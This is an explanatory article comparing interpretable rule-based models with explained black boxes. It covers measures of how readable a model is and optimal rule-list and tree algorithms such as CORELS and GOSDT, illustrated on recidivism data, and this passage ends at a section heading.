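# Simple rule-based models or explained black boxes: simulating a model by hand, answering what-if questions, and the cost in accuracy

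## Two ways to understand a prediction model

A predictive model uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, whether a patient has the flu, or whether a person will commit another offence after release from jail. Banks, hospitals and courts use such estimates to make decisions about people. Those people, and the officials responsible for the decisions, may want to know where an estimate came from. To make this possible, a developer can either restrict the model from the start to a form that a person can read, or train whatever model predicts best and then apply a separate method to explain its output.

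### Data, training and error

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), where *x* is the input and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers or rules that distinguish this function from others of its kind. During training, or fitting, an algorithm takes past cases with known outcomes and looks for parameters that make the function's output agree with those outcomes. The parameters then stay fixed when the function runs on new cases.

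Most models that people can read work on tabular data, with one row for each case and one column for each feature, such as age or number of past offences. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, call the table the most understandable data format for humans. Images and text are also easy for people to understand, but an algorithm needs them as long vectors of numbers, which people can't read. Tables usually take work to build. For *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), Rudin, Wang and Coker computed one row per person from raw records of charges, arrests and jail stays in Broward County, Florida. A column such as "number of priors" therefore depends on someone's decisions about what to count.

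Training error is the share of training cases that the model gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among cases that the developer kept out of training. Test error is the figure that matters, because a model can reach a low training error without learning anything useful. Gambhir and colleagues give the extreme case of a look-up table that stores every training case with its outcome. It reproduces the training data perfectly but cannot predict the outcome of any other case. A model with much lower training error than test error has overfitted, meaning it has matched chance patterns in the training sample that do not recur.

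*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test cases. The test therefore covers only new cases of the same kind, and a low test error doesn't show that the model will be accurate in a different county, in a later decade, or where its own use changes how people behave.

### A model with three rules

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a complete model for predicting recidivism, that is, reoffending. It uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences, and it predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

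1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A man of 22 with two prior offences is too old for rule 1. He meets both conditions of rule 2, so the prediction is arrest, and the reader can stop without looking at rule 3. A man of 30 with the same record matches none of the three rules, so the last line applies and the prediction is no arrest.

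The same exercise turns up predictions that a judge might dispute. The model predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, but no arrest for a 19-year-old woman with three, because rule 1 covers only men, rule 2 starts at age 21 and rule 3 requires at least four prior offences. Anyone can find these predictions by hand in a minute, whether or not they are sensible.

An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by searching through possible lists, although they resemble a rule of thumb that an experienced person might use. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018) ran it on Broward County records compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. The records covered 7,214 people, of whom 6,907 had complete records, and 46 per cent of those 6,907 had faced a new charge within two years. (Rudin calls this outcome an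 arrest, but the data record new charges.) The researchers divided the records into ten parts and tested on each part a list fitted to the other nine. The ten lists differed slightly from one another and from the printed one, mainly in where the age bands fell. On average they were right for 66.5 per cent of the test cases, whereas predicting "no arrest" for everybody would have been right for about 54 per cent. Across the rule lists and trees that the researchers compared, average training accuracy never exceeded average test accuracy by more than about one percentage point, so overfitting was not a problem.

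They chose this dataset because of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that combines more than 130 factors and that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS was right on 66.0 per cent of the same test cases. All of these percentages are somewhat uncertain because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a data-processing mistake in ProPublica's two-year file.

### Forms of model

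The three-rule recidivism model is a rule list, an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the prediction. A rule set has no order. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes a version in which a case is positive if it satisfies at least one rule and negative otherwise. The recidivism model is also a rule set of this kind, because its three rules all predict arrest and would give the same answers in any order. When some rules in a list predict arrest and others predict no arrest, the order matters, and a reader interpreting rule 5 has to remember that rules 1 to 4 did not apply.

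A decision tree tests one condition on the case, goes left or right according to the result, and repeats this until it reaches an end point, or leaf, that holds the prediction. Every case ends in exactly one leaf. A rule list is a tree in which one branch of each test leads directly to a leaf, and as Angelino and colleagues note, any tree can also be rewritten as a list.

Other readable models add things up. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results,

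*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*<sub>p</sub>*x*<sub>p</sub>,

and a classifier of this kind predicts "yes" when the total passes a threshold. It is sparse when most of the weights are zero, so that only a few features count. A scoring system is a sparse linear model with small whole numbers as weights. An invented example would give one point for being under 25 and two points for having more than three prior offences, and would predict arrest at two points or more. Doctors have long used such scores; APACHE III, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care, is one.

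An additive model keeps the sum but replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *f*<sub>p</sub>(*x*<sub>p</sub>).

Risk might fall steeply between ages 18 and 25 and hardly at all after 40, which a single weight for age could not express. Training an additive model produces a separate curve for each feature, and people read the model by looking at the graphs. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) credits this approach with "partial interpretability". Vidal and Ferry count scoring systems and additive models among the easiest to understand, because each feature contributes independently of the others. This independence is also a weakness, because Rule 2 above depends on age and record together, and a plain sum has no term for that combination unless the developer adds one. Some additive models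 therefore include terms for pairs of features, and *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) lists this variant among the more flexible interpretable models.

Two other kinds of model serve mainly as the complex side of the comparison. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data, and the forest averages their outputs or takes a vote. In boosting, the algorithm adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain. Vidal and Ferry observe that single trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks, where ensembles dominate. A neural network passes its input through successive layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it. The network can have millions or billions of weights.

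Rule lists, trees and additive models all become harder to follow as they grow (*How Simple Can It Get?*, 2026), so a model's type alone does not settle whether people can read it. Researchers also disagree about borderline cases. Gambhir and colleagues place tree ensembles among the "somewhat interpretable" models, while Rudin groups boosted trees and random forests with the complex ones. From here on, an interpretable model is one whose own form is constrained so that people can follow how it computes its output. Many authors call such models "inherently" or "intrinsically" interpretable.

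### Black boxes and explanations after the fact

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. A large neural network is too complicated even if its owner publishes every weight. Gambhir and colleagues compare it to a pseudo-random number generator, whose next output a person could work out from the code in principle but not in practice. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret. Experts designed it by hand, without machine learning, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would be an interpretable model if the company released it. Disclosure alone would therefore make COMPAS understandable, but it would do little for the network.

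The second way is post-hoc explanation, which leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate method to describe its behaviour. These methods differ mostly in what the user receives.

A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, that a developer trains to stand in for a whole black box. The developer trains it on the black box's predictions instead of the real outcomes. Its fidelity is how closely its predictions match those of the black box. A surrogate with high fidelity can still be inaccurate if the black box it copies is inaccurate.

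*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a black box one prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the black box on each, gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and fits a sparse linear model to the outputs. The user gets a short list of features with weights. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the list shows sneezing and headache counting towards that prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it. LIME needs only the black box's outputs, so it works on any model. Explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest took under three seconds on a laptop. The weights describe the model only for cases close to the one being explained.

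SHAP also returns one number per feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the average prediction, φ<sub>0</sub>, and divide the distance between it and the prediction for this case among the features, so that

*f*(*x*) = φ<sub>0</sub> + φ<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub> + … + φ<sub>M</sub>.

The method finds the shares by revealing the features one at a time, recording how far each one moves the expected prediction, and averaging over every possible order. For a linear model with independent features, each share is the feature's weight times its distance from its average. If each prior offence adds 0.05 to a risk estimate and the average person has three, someone with five gets +0.10 for that feature. For most other models the shares are hard to compute exactly, so the software usually approximates them. Lundberg and Lee offer the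 method for complex models, since "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself."

Image models are commonly explained with a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. The usual method takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Lipton warns that the map is strictly local, and that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

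A counterfactual explanation describes a minimal change to the input that would have reversed the prediction. Rudin's example is a loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses such statements as a way for people to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. For the 22-year-old man with two prior offences, one counterfactual is that the model would have predicted no arrest if he had had only one prior offence. A reader can find this counterfactual in the rules without a separate method.

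### The model and the world

Both routes lead to an understanding of how a model works, which Rudin distinguishes from an understanding of how the world works. Lipton retells a case that shows the difference. A model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned *lower* risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. It was correct to say that asthma lowered the model's prediction, but anyone who took this to mean that asthma lowers the risk of death and sent such patients home would have put them in danger. A readable form makes a pattern like this easier to notice but does not explain it. Angelino and colleagues also stress that their rule lists are predictive and not causal, so the second rule is not evidence that two or three earlier offences *make* a person of 22 offend again.

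Researchers use the terms differently, which can cause confusion. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean grasping a model's structure and "explainability" to mean connecting it with knowledge of the subject, while Rudin uses "explainable" for black boxes with a post-hoc explanation.

Rudin objects to explainable machine learning in this last sense. Rudin argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models that are interpretable in themselves, instead of black boxes with explanations attached, and adds that interpretable models need not be less accurate, especially when the data are tabular and the features are meaningful.

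## What makes a model simple enough to work through by hand

A reader can work through the three-rule recidivism model in under a minute. Most fitted models are larger, and researchers disagree about how large a model can be before it stops being readable and about what to count when measuring size. Much of the discussion starts from Lipton, who separates three levels at which a model can be transparent.

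A model as a whole is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.

*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to make sense by itself, as when a node in a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Anonymous or heavily engineered features don't meet this requirement. Lipton warns that a part can also look clearer than it is. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

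*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new data. Deep neural networks offer no such guarantee. This guarantee may reassure a developer who has to retrain a model automatically, but it does not help anyone check a prediction. Even a linear model with 50,000 weights, too many to work through by hand, has algorithmic transparency. Lipton adds that human decision-makers have none of the three kinds of transparency.

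### The size of the model and the length of the calculation

The case for simple models rests mainly on simulatability. Lipton thinks it may come in two forms, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the amount of computation needed for a single input. The two can differ greatly in a balanced decision tree. If every path through the tree contains ten tests, the tree has up to 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 leaves and 1,023 tests in all. Reading the whole tree would take hours, but a person can work out any one prediction with ten comparisons. An eleventh level would double the size of the tree and add one comparison to each prediction.

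A linear model has no such gap, because every non-zero weight can affect every prediction. Rule lists fall in between. With the recidivism model, a reader can stop at rule 1 for a 19-year-old man but has to check all three rules for a 30-year-old man.

Which form matters depends on the reader's purpose. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defence lawyer who wants to verify a client's risk score. The lawyer needs only the client's path through the tree. A court deciding whether to adopt the model needs to know how it treats everybody, and the ten-test path is little help with that.

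Lipton does not define "reasonable" time but argues that human limits keep disagreement about it within a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that, on either reading, linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not automatically interpretable. A deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Counting rules and features

If a model's type doesn't show whether someone can work through it by hand, the next step is to measure its size. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) measures linear models by the number and magnitude of their non-zero weights, and rule models by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

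These counts work well for comparing models of the same type. Comparing different types requires a common unit, and the choice of unit is partly arbitrary. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) treats the variables at a tree's nodes, the conditions in a rule and the coefficients of a linear model as equivalent. Even with a common unit, the same function can have different sizes in different forms. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) notes that a tree of depth four can have 16 leaves, and that if half of them predict "yes", the matching rule set may need eight rules of four conditions each. The tree then has 15 tests and the rule set 32 conditions, although they give identical answers.

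Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, proposes two counts that correspond to Lipton's two forms of simulatability. The first is the number of conditions a reviewer must read to check the whole model, and the second is the average number consulted for one prediction. An additive model of a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features came to more than 12,000 units on the first count, because the software divides each curve into many small steps. A doctor would look at 30 graphs, perhaps with a few more for pairs of features, rather than read every step. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the counts measure a model's structure, not the effort of reading it.

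### Seven, plus or minus two

Fixed limits on model size often come from psychology. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defends sparsity partly by arguing that people can handle only 7 ± 2 "cognitive entities" at once, a figure from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) treats five to nine conditions as the limit of human understanding and criticises deeper trees for exceeding it. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) caps its checklists at six rules so that staff can memorise them.

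The number is less firm than these uses suggest. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Miller only cautiously asked whether the recurring six or seven was more than a coincidence. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* reports that later research lowered the estimate to 4 ± 1 chunks, where a chunk is a meaningful group such as the digits 911. The limit also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites experiments in which people retained around eight digits or nearly six words, but only one or two shaded cubes.

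A larger problem is that these experiments measure what people remember when the material is out of sight. Someone with a printed model does not have to remember it. They only need to keep track of the current node when following a decision tree, or the running total when adding up a score. A list of 40 rules is tedious to work through on paper, but the reader deals with one rule at a time.

Working-memory research therefore supports short models when people have to use them from memory or want to hold the entire model in mind at once, which is Lipton's strictest version of transparency. It also supports keeping each rule short, since a reader may have to combine all of the rule's conditions. It doesn't show that people can follow a model with nine rules but not one with ten.

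A larger model is sometimes more useful than the smallest one. Rudin and colleagues, who favour sparsity, concede that people resist very simple explanations of complicated matters. They suggest that a lender might prefer several small models, for credit history, past defaults and so on, whose results feed into a larger one. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two trees for a mushroom dataset. One tests only whether the mushroom has no odour, and the other has an average path of 6.1 tests. Anybody can simulate the one-test tree, but it shows almost nothing about how the features combine, which a reader can see in the larger tree.

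### Newly defined concepts

The number of rules also doesn't measure how much a reader has to learn before using them. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "cognitive chunk" for a combination of conditions that may recur across several rules. The developer can write the combination out each time or define it once and refer to it by name. A recidivism model might define "young repeat offender" as a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and use the phrase in four rules.

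A developer can shorten a model's rules by naming a combination of conditions, such as "young repeat offender", but this may make the model harder to use. In experiments by Lage and colleagues, new combinations, or chunks, slowed people down more than extra length did, and named chunks took longer than chunks written out inside the rules. Chunks help when they are already familiar. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA because people know the three agencies, whereas they have to look up what a developer means by "young repeat offender".

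### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues count the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on one input. Their example is a decision tree with two inputs, *a* and *b*, in which one case reaches a leaf after five tests and another after ten.

| Input | Tests on the path | Arithmetic operations | True-or-false operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = −80, *b* = 200 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
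| *a* = −64, *b* = 115 | 10 | 11 | 21 | 32 |

At each test, the program looks up a value, which the researchers count as arithmetic, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes the comparison that sends it left or right. The end of the path adds two more operations, so a path with *d* tests takes 3*d* + 2 operations. Both cases run through the same tree, so the count reflects the length of the calculation and does not depend on the size of the model.

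This measure applies to any model a computer can run. Unlike a count of leaves or weights, it can be used to examine Lipton's suggestion that a small neural network might be easier to follow than a deep tree. In a study of 1,000 people, participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

Counting operations is a rough measure of human work. Multiplying −218 by 0.2 counts as one operation, and so does checking whether a node is a leaf, which a person can see at once on a diagram. The last step of a logistic regression, a linear model that converts its total into a probability, involves raising a number to a power. The researchers suggested that participants type the formula for that step into a search engine.

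### Predicting the effect of a change

All the measures so far are for a reader who wants to reproduce the model's output. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, argue that answering what-if questions is a better criterion. They call a model intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how changing a feature will affect the output, and can reliably modify how the model responds. The second condition means that a doctor who notices that a pneumonia model lowers the predicted risk for asthma patients should be able to set the asthma term to zero.

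Weld and Bansal claim that anyone who can simulate a model can also predict the effect of a change, "but not vice versa". Simulation is enough to predict the effect of any particular change, since the user can calculate the output before and after it. But this takes two calculations, and the second may be longer. In Slack and colleagues' tree, moving from the first input in the table to the second raises the number of operations from 17 to 32. Participants in Lage and colleagues' experiments were less accurate on questions about changes than on plain simulation. A person who wants to find a change that would reverse a decision may have to try a great many, and for some models this search is hard even for a computer.

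For the second half of the claim, Weld and Bansal use a linear model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Each word has a weight, and the model adds up the weights of the words that occur:

score = *b* + the sum of *w*<sub>i</sub> over the words *i* in the text.

Suppose the model has 5,000 weights and a film review contains 200 different words. To simulate the model, a reader would have to look up 200 numbers and add them, which few people would do without a mistake. But the reader can work out the effect of changing one word without looking up the other 199. If "dull" has a weight of −1.2 and "slow" has a weight of −0.4, deleting "dull" would raise the score by 1.2, and replacing it with "slow" would raise the score by 0.8.

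The example supports the claim for the score, but to predict a label or a probability, the user needs the original score as well as the weight. Suppose the model calls a review positive when its score is above zero. Deleting "dull" changes the label to positive if the score was −0.5, but not if it was −3. Similarly, in a logistic model, a rise of 1.2 takes the probability from 50 to about 77 per cent if the score starts at 0, but only from 98.2 to 99.5 per cent if it starts at 4. Software can easily display the original score, so in practice this is a small obstacle.

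A model that is easy to simulate by hand can be hard to use for what-if questions, and vice versa. A linear model with thousands of weights is hard to simulate, but a reader can easily work out the effect of changing a single word. A deep tree is easy to simulate for one case, but changing a feature near the top can send the case down a different branch, which the reader then has to trace from that point.

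### Readable rules that add up to an unreadable model

What-if questions about the text model are easy to answer because each word has one weight, whatever the other words are. Models that add up rules often lack this property, even though each rule is short. Krishnamoorthy examined three such methods on five datasets. RuleFit takes rules from a tree ensemble and fits a sparse linear model to them, so every rule that applies to a case adds its weight. FIGS grows a small set of trees and adds their outputs. SIRUS keeps the rules that recur often in a random forest and averages their results.

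In a RuleFit model of a dataset on crabs, the rule "index ≤ 23.5, FL ≤ 17.3 and BD ≤ 11.45" has a weight of −1.23, and the rule "index ≤ 26.0, FL ≤ 17.75 and BD ≤ 11.3" has a weight of +0.17. Each rule covers 38 crabs in the training data, and 36 crabs are covered by both. A reader who finds only the second rule would conclude that such measurements raise the score, but for those 36 crabs the two rules together lower it by 1.06.

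What-if questions about this model are also awkward to answer. If a crab with an index of 20 and a BD of 11 has its FL raised from 17.2 to 17.4, it no longer meets the first rule but still meets the second, so their combined contribution goes from −1.06 to +0.17. A reader couldn't predict this from either rule alone, and there are usually more than two to consider. Across the five datasets, the average number of RuleFit rules that applied to a new case ranged from 6.7 to 19.2, and one crab triggered 35.

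The other two methods limit the problem but do not remove it. In FIGS, exactly one leaf per tree applies, so each prediction had between 1 and 18 contributions. In SIRUS, all ten rules contributed to every prediction, because each rule adds one value when its condition holds and another when it does not.

Krishnamoorthy does not regard any of this as a mathematical error, and a patient reader could still add up 35 numbers. The analysis also motivates Krishnamoorthy's own rival method, and it uses only one training/test split of each dataset. But the crab rules are a clear example of a model that people would struggle to follow even though it is decomposable in Lipton's sense, at least rule by rule.

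Rule sets that choose a label instead of adding weights can have a related difficulty. When two rules disagree about a case, some methods rank the rules and follow the higher-ranked one. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) points out that this ranking brings back a hidden order, so a rule's effect depends on its rank as well as its conditions.

### Features that the reader does not understand

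A person can apply the crab rules without knowing what "FL", "BD" or "index" stands for. The same is true of Slack and colleagues' tree, whose inputs are deliberately just letters. A short rule list over such features would score well on every measure described above, but a reader could not judge whether its rules were sensible. Guidotti and colleagues (2025) therefore count a model as interpretable only if its users already understand what each feature means. Weld and Bansal note that people who are confused about a model's terms cannot ask meaningful what-if questions.

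*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire intended to measure how well people understand a model's features. People rate their agreement with eight statements about a numerical feature or nine about a categorical one. Some statements concern the feature itself, such as "I know what this feature measures", and others concern whether it is a sensible and fair basis for the prediction. In the study, 1,440 adults in English-speaking countries each rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring. The researchers used half the sample to select the statements and the other half to confirm that the answers fell into the same two groups.

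The scale records whether people *think* they understand a feature, and nobody checked whether they were right. It also leaves out Weld and Bansal's criterion. A focus group prompted the statement "I know how a change in the feature's value would impact the outcome" in an early draft, but the final version has no such item.

A follow-up study, *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), used the scale to choose features for models that predict smoking and the loss of telephone customers. From the ten most predictive features, the researchers kept the five that people rated most understandable. Compared with using the five most predictive, this changed test accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.2 percentage points. The ratings came from only 54 people, whom the researchers did not select as likely users of the models, and the study did not test whether anyone understood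 the resulting explanations better.

The lowest-rated feature in the smoking data was "hearing (left)", and in the telephone data it was "Partner". Both are ordinary words, but the researchers suspect that people did not know how these features were recorded in the data. They recommend that developers document a feature's values as well as its name.

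## Fitting short rule lists and small decision trees

Finding a good rule list with even three rules may involve comparing many candidates. For the recidivism data, Angelino and colleagues gave CORELS about 122 conditions to choose from, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". These allow about 1.8 million different three-rule lists (122 × 121 × 120), and a fourth rule multiplies that number by 119. Most software for rule lists and trees avoids this search by building the model one step at a time and never revising an earlier step.

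### Growing a tree one split at a time

CART (1984) and C4.5 (1993) are the best-known greedy algorithms for fitting decision trees. Greedy means that they make whichever choice looks best at the moment. Each algorithm starts with all the training cases, tries every available test, and keeps the one that best separates positive from negative cases. It then does the same for each of the two resulting groups.

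Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, measure separation by entropy. For a group in which a share *p* of the cases is positive, the entropy is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

It is zero when all the cases have the same outcome and highest when half are positive. The algorithm picks the test that gives the lowest average entropy in the two groups, weighted by their sizes. (CART normally uses a similar measure, Gini impurity.)

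Suppose that 50 of 100 people reoffended. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1. Of these people, 40 had more than three prior offences, and 30 of them reoffended, as did 20 of the other 60. Splitting on prior offences lowers the average entropy to 0.88. Of the 80 men, 42 reoffended, as did 8 of the 20 women. Splitting on sex lowers the average only to 0.99. The greedy algorithm therefore puts prior offences at the top of the tree.

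This procedure can miss features that are useful only in combination. Suppose a case is positive when exactly one of two features, A and B, is present, and all four combinations are equally common. Half the cases are positive whether or not A is present, and the same is true of B, so neither feature lowers the entropy by itself. If an irrelevant feature C is slightly associated with the outcome in the training sample by chance, the algorithm will put C at the top. It then has to test A and B on both sides of C, which takes seven tests and eight leaves, whereas a tree without C needs three tests and four leaves.

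On Monk 2, a standard test dataset, Rudin and colleagues compare a 16-leaf CART tree with a nine-leaf tree that has the best possible balance of accuracy and size.

Developers limit the growth of greedy trees by requiring a minimum number of cases in each leaf, or by cutting branches back afterwards. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, object that neither method shows how far the resulting tree is from the best one. Babbar and colleagues report that two earlier comparisons found an average accuracy gap of one to two percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, and that one of them found gaps of up to ten points on some datasets.

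### A penalty for size

The alternative is to define in advance what counts as the best model and then search for it. For a rule list with *K* rules, not counting the final "otherwise" line, Angelino and colleagues minimise

training error + λ*K*,

where λ (lambda) is a small number that the developer chooses. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule costs as much as misclassifying one per cent of the training cases, so a longer list has a better score only if each added rule lowers the error by more than one percentage point. For trees, Lin and colleagues use the same formula with the number of leaves in place of *K*.

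The penalty also limits which lists can be optimal. A list with no rules, which predicts the more common outcome for everybody, is wrong at most half the time, so it scores at most 0.5. At λ = 0.01, the penalty for fifty rules alone adds 0.5 to the score, so an optimal list cannot have more than 50 rules. Each rule must also be right for at least one per cent of the training cases, or deleting it would improve the score. The recidivism lists were fitted with λ = 0.005 on about 6,200 training cases, so each rule had to be right for at least 32 people.

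Finding the true minimum is useful even if the developer ends up rejecting the model. If a rule list fitted by a greedy algorithm predicts poorly, the developer cannot tell whether short lists are unsuited to the data or the algorithm missed a good one. Angelino and colleagues wanted to answer this question for recidivism before anyone turned to a black box.

### How CORELS searches through rule lists

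CORELS starts with a set of conditions. The researchers turned age, sex and criminal record into 13 yes-or-no features and combined them into conditions with at most two parts. Conditions that hold for less than a fraction λ of the cases can be left out, because they cannot appear in an optimal list. CORELS doesn't have to search for the predictions, because each rule predicts whichever outcome is more common among the training cases it decides. The "otherwise" line does the same for the remaining cases.

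The algorithm starts with an empty list and adds one rule at a time at the end. Every unfinished list is the beginning of many longer ones. Because the first rule that applies decides, later rules cannot change the predictions for cases that the beginning already covers, so its errors on those cases are permanent. This gives a lower bound on the score of any list with that beginning:

errors of the beginning ÷ number of training cases + λ × number of rules so far.

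Suppose there are 100 training cases, λ is 0.01, and the best complete list so far scores 0.35. If the first two rules of a list already make 34 errors, any list that starts with them will score at least 0.34 + 0.02 = 0.36. This lower bound is worse than 0.35, so CORELS discards all of those lists. With 122 conditions, this eliminates 120 lists of three rules and 14,280 lists of four.

A two-rule beginning with 32 errors has a lower bound of 0.34, so without more rules it could still have the best score if its "otherwise" line made no errors. Adding a third rule would be pointless, because the score would then be at least 0.35.

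The algorithm can raise the bound further when people with identical features have different outcomes. If ten people not yet covered by a rule have the same age band, sex and record, and six of them reoffended, any list will be wrong about at least four of them. CORELS adds these unavoidable errors to the errors already made. This greatly sped up the search in some of the experiments.

Two beginnings that contain the same conditions in a different order leave the same people for later rules, so CORELS also keeps only the order whose bound is lower. With 100 conditions and up to five rules, this cuts the maximum number of beginnings from about 9.1 billion to 390 million, before any other reductions. With 1,000 conditions and up to ten rules, the reduction is a factor of about 360,000.

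Each check also has to be fast, so CORELS stores every condition as a string of bits, one per training case, with a 1 wherever the condition holds. Suppose there are six cases, the string 110101 marks those that earlier rules have not covered, and the next condition is 011100. Keeping a 1 only where both strings have one gives 010100, so the new rule covers the second and fourth cases. Comparing this string with the outcomes in the same way shows how many of the covered cases are positive. A computer can do this for many cases at once. CORELS has also stored the bound for the earlier rules, so it only needs to count the new rule's errors.

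The search ends when no lists are left to extend. By then every list has been examined or ruled out, which proves the best one found is optimal. Angelino and colleagues report that CORELS generally found the optimal list within seconds and completed the proof within about ten minutes.

The researchers also used records of 325,800 people whom New York police had frisked or searched on suspicion of carrying a weapon. This dataset is almost 50 times as large as the recidivism data, but they used only 28 conditions for it, each with a single part. The number of conditions matters more than the number of cases, because an extra condition adds new lists at every length, while an extra case only lengthens the strings.

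### From lists to trees

Trees are harder to optimise than lists because both branches of a test can lead to further tests. Lin and colleagues cite a 1976 proof that finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard, so no algorithm can be fast on every dataset unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The proof concerns the worst case, and real datasets can be much easier. Vidal and Ferry note that general-purpose solvers for a related class of hard problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and better hardware.

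GOSDT, the algorithm that Lin and colleagues introduced, relies on dynamic programming, which means solving a large problem by way of smaller ones and storing their solutions. Once a test has divided the cases into two groups, the best subtree for one group does not depend on what happens in the other. The best score for a group of cases *S* is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

- the score of a single leaf, which is its errors as a share of all training cases, plus λ;
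- the lowest value, over all available tests, of best score(cases that pass) + best score(cases that fail).

GOSDT identifies a group by the cases in it, regardless of which tests led to it. "Under 25, then male" and "male, then under 25" pick out the same people, so the algorithm solves the problem for that group only once. An earlier method, DL8.5, indexed its stored solutions by the tests and could solve the same problem several times.

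For each group, GOSDT also keeps a lower and an upper limit on the best score. The upper limit starts as the score of a single leaf, and the lower limit as λ plus the unavoidable errors on identical cases. They move closer together during the search. For example, if no tree beginning with a test on age can score below 0.30, and the algorithm has already found a tree beginning with prior offences that scores 0.28, it can drop the age test without finding the best tree that begins with it. When the two limits for the whole dataset meet, the tree is optimal. If the user stops the search early, the gap between them shows how much better the best tree could be.

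GOSDT can also optimise measures other than plain error, such as AUC or balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative ones. This matters for data such as the weapon searches, where police found a weapon in only about three per cent of cases and a model that always predicts "no weapon" would be about 97 per cent accurate. Angelino and colleagues had instead resampled the training data until the two outcomes were about equally common.

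Lin and colleagues found that GOSDT easily handled tens of thousands of cases but worked best with a small or medium number of features. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues wrote that state-of-the-art methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes. They called matching CART's speed a "lofty goal".

### Guesses from a black box

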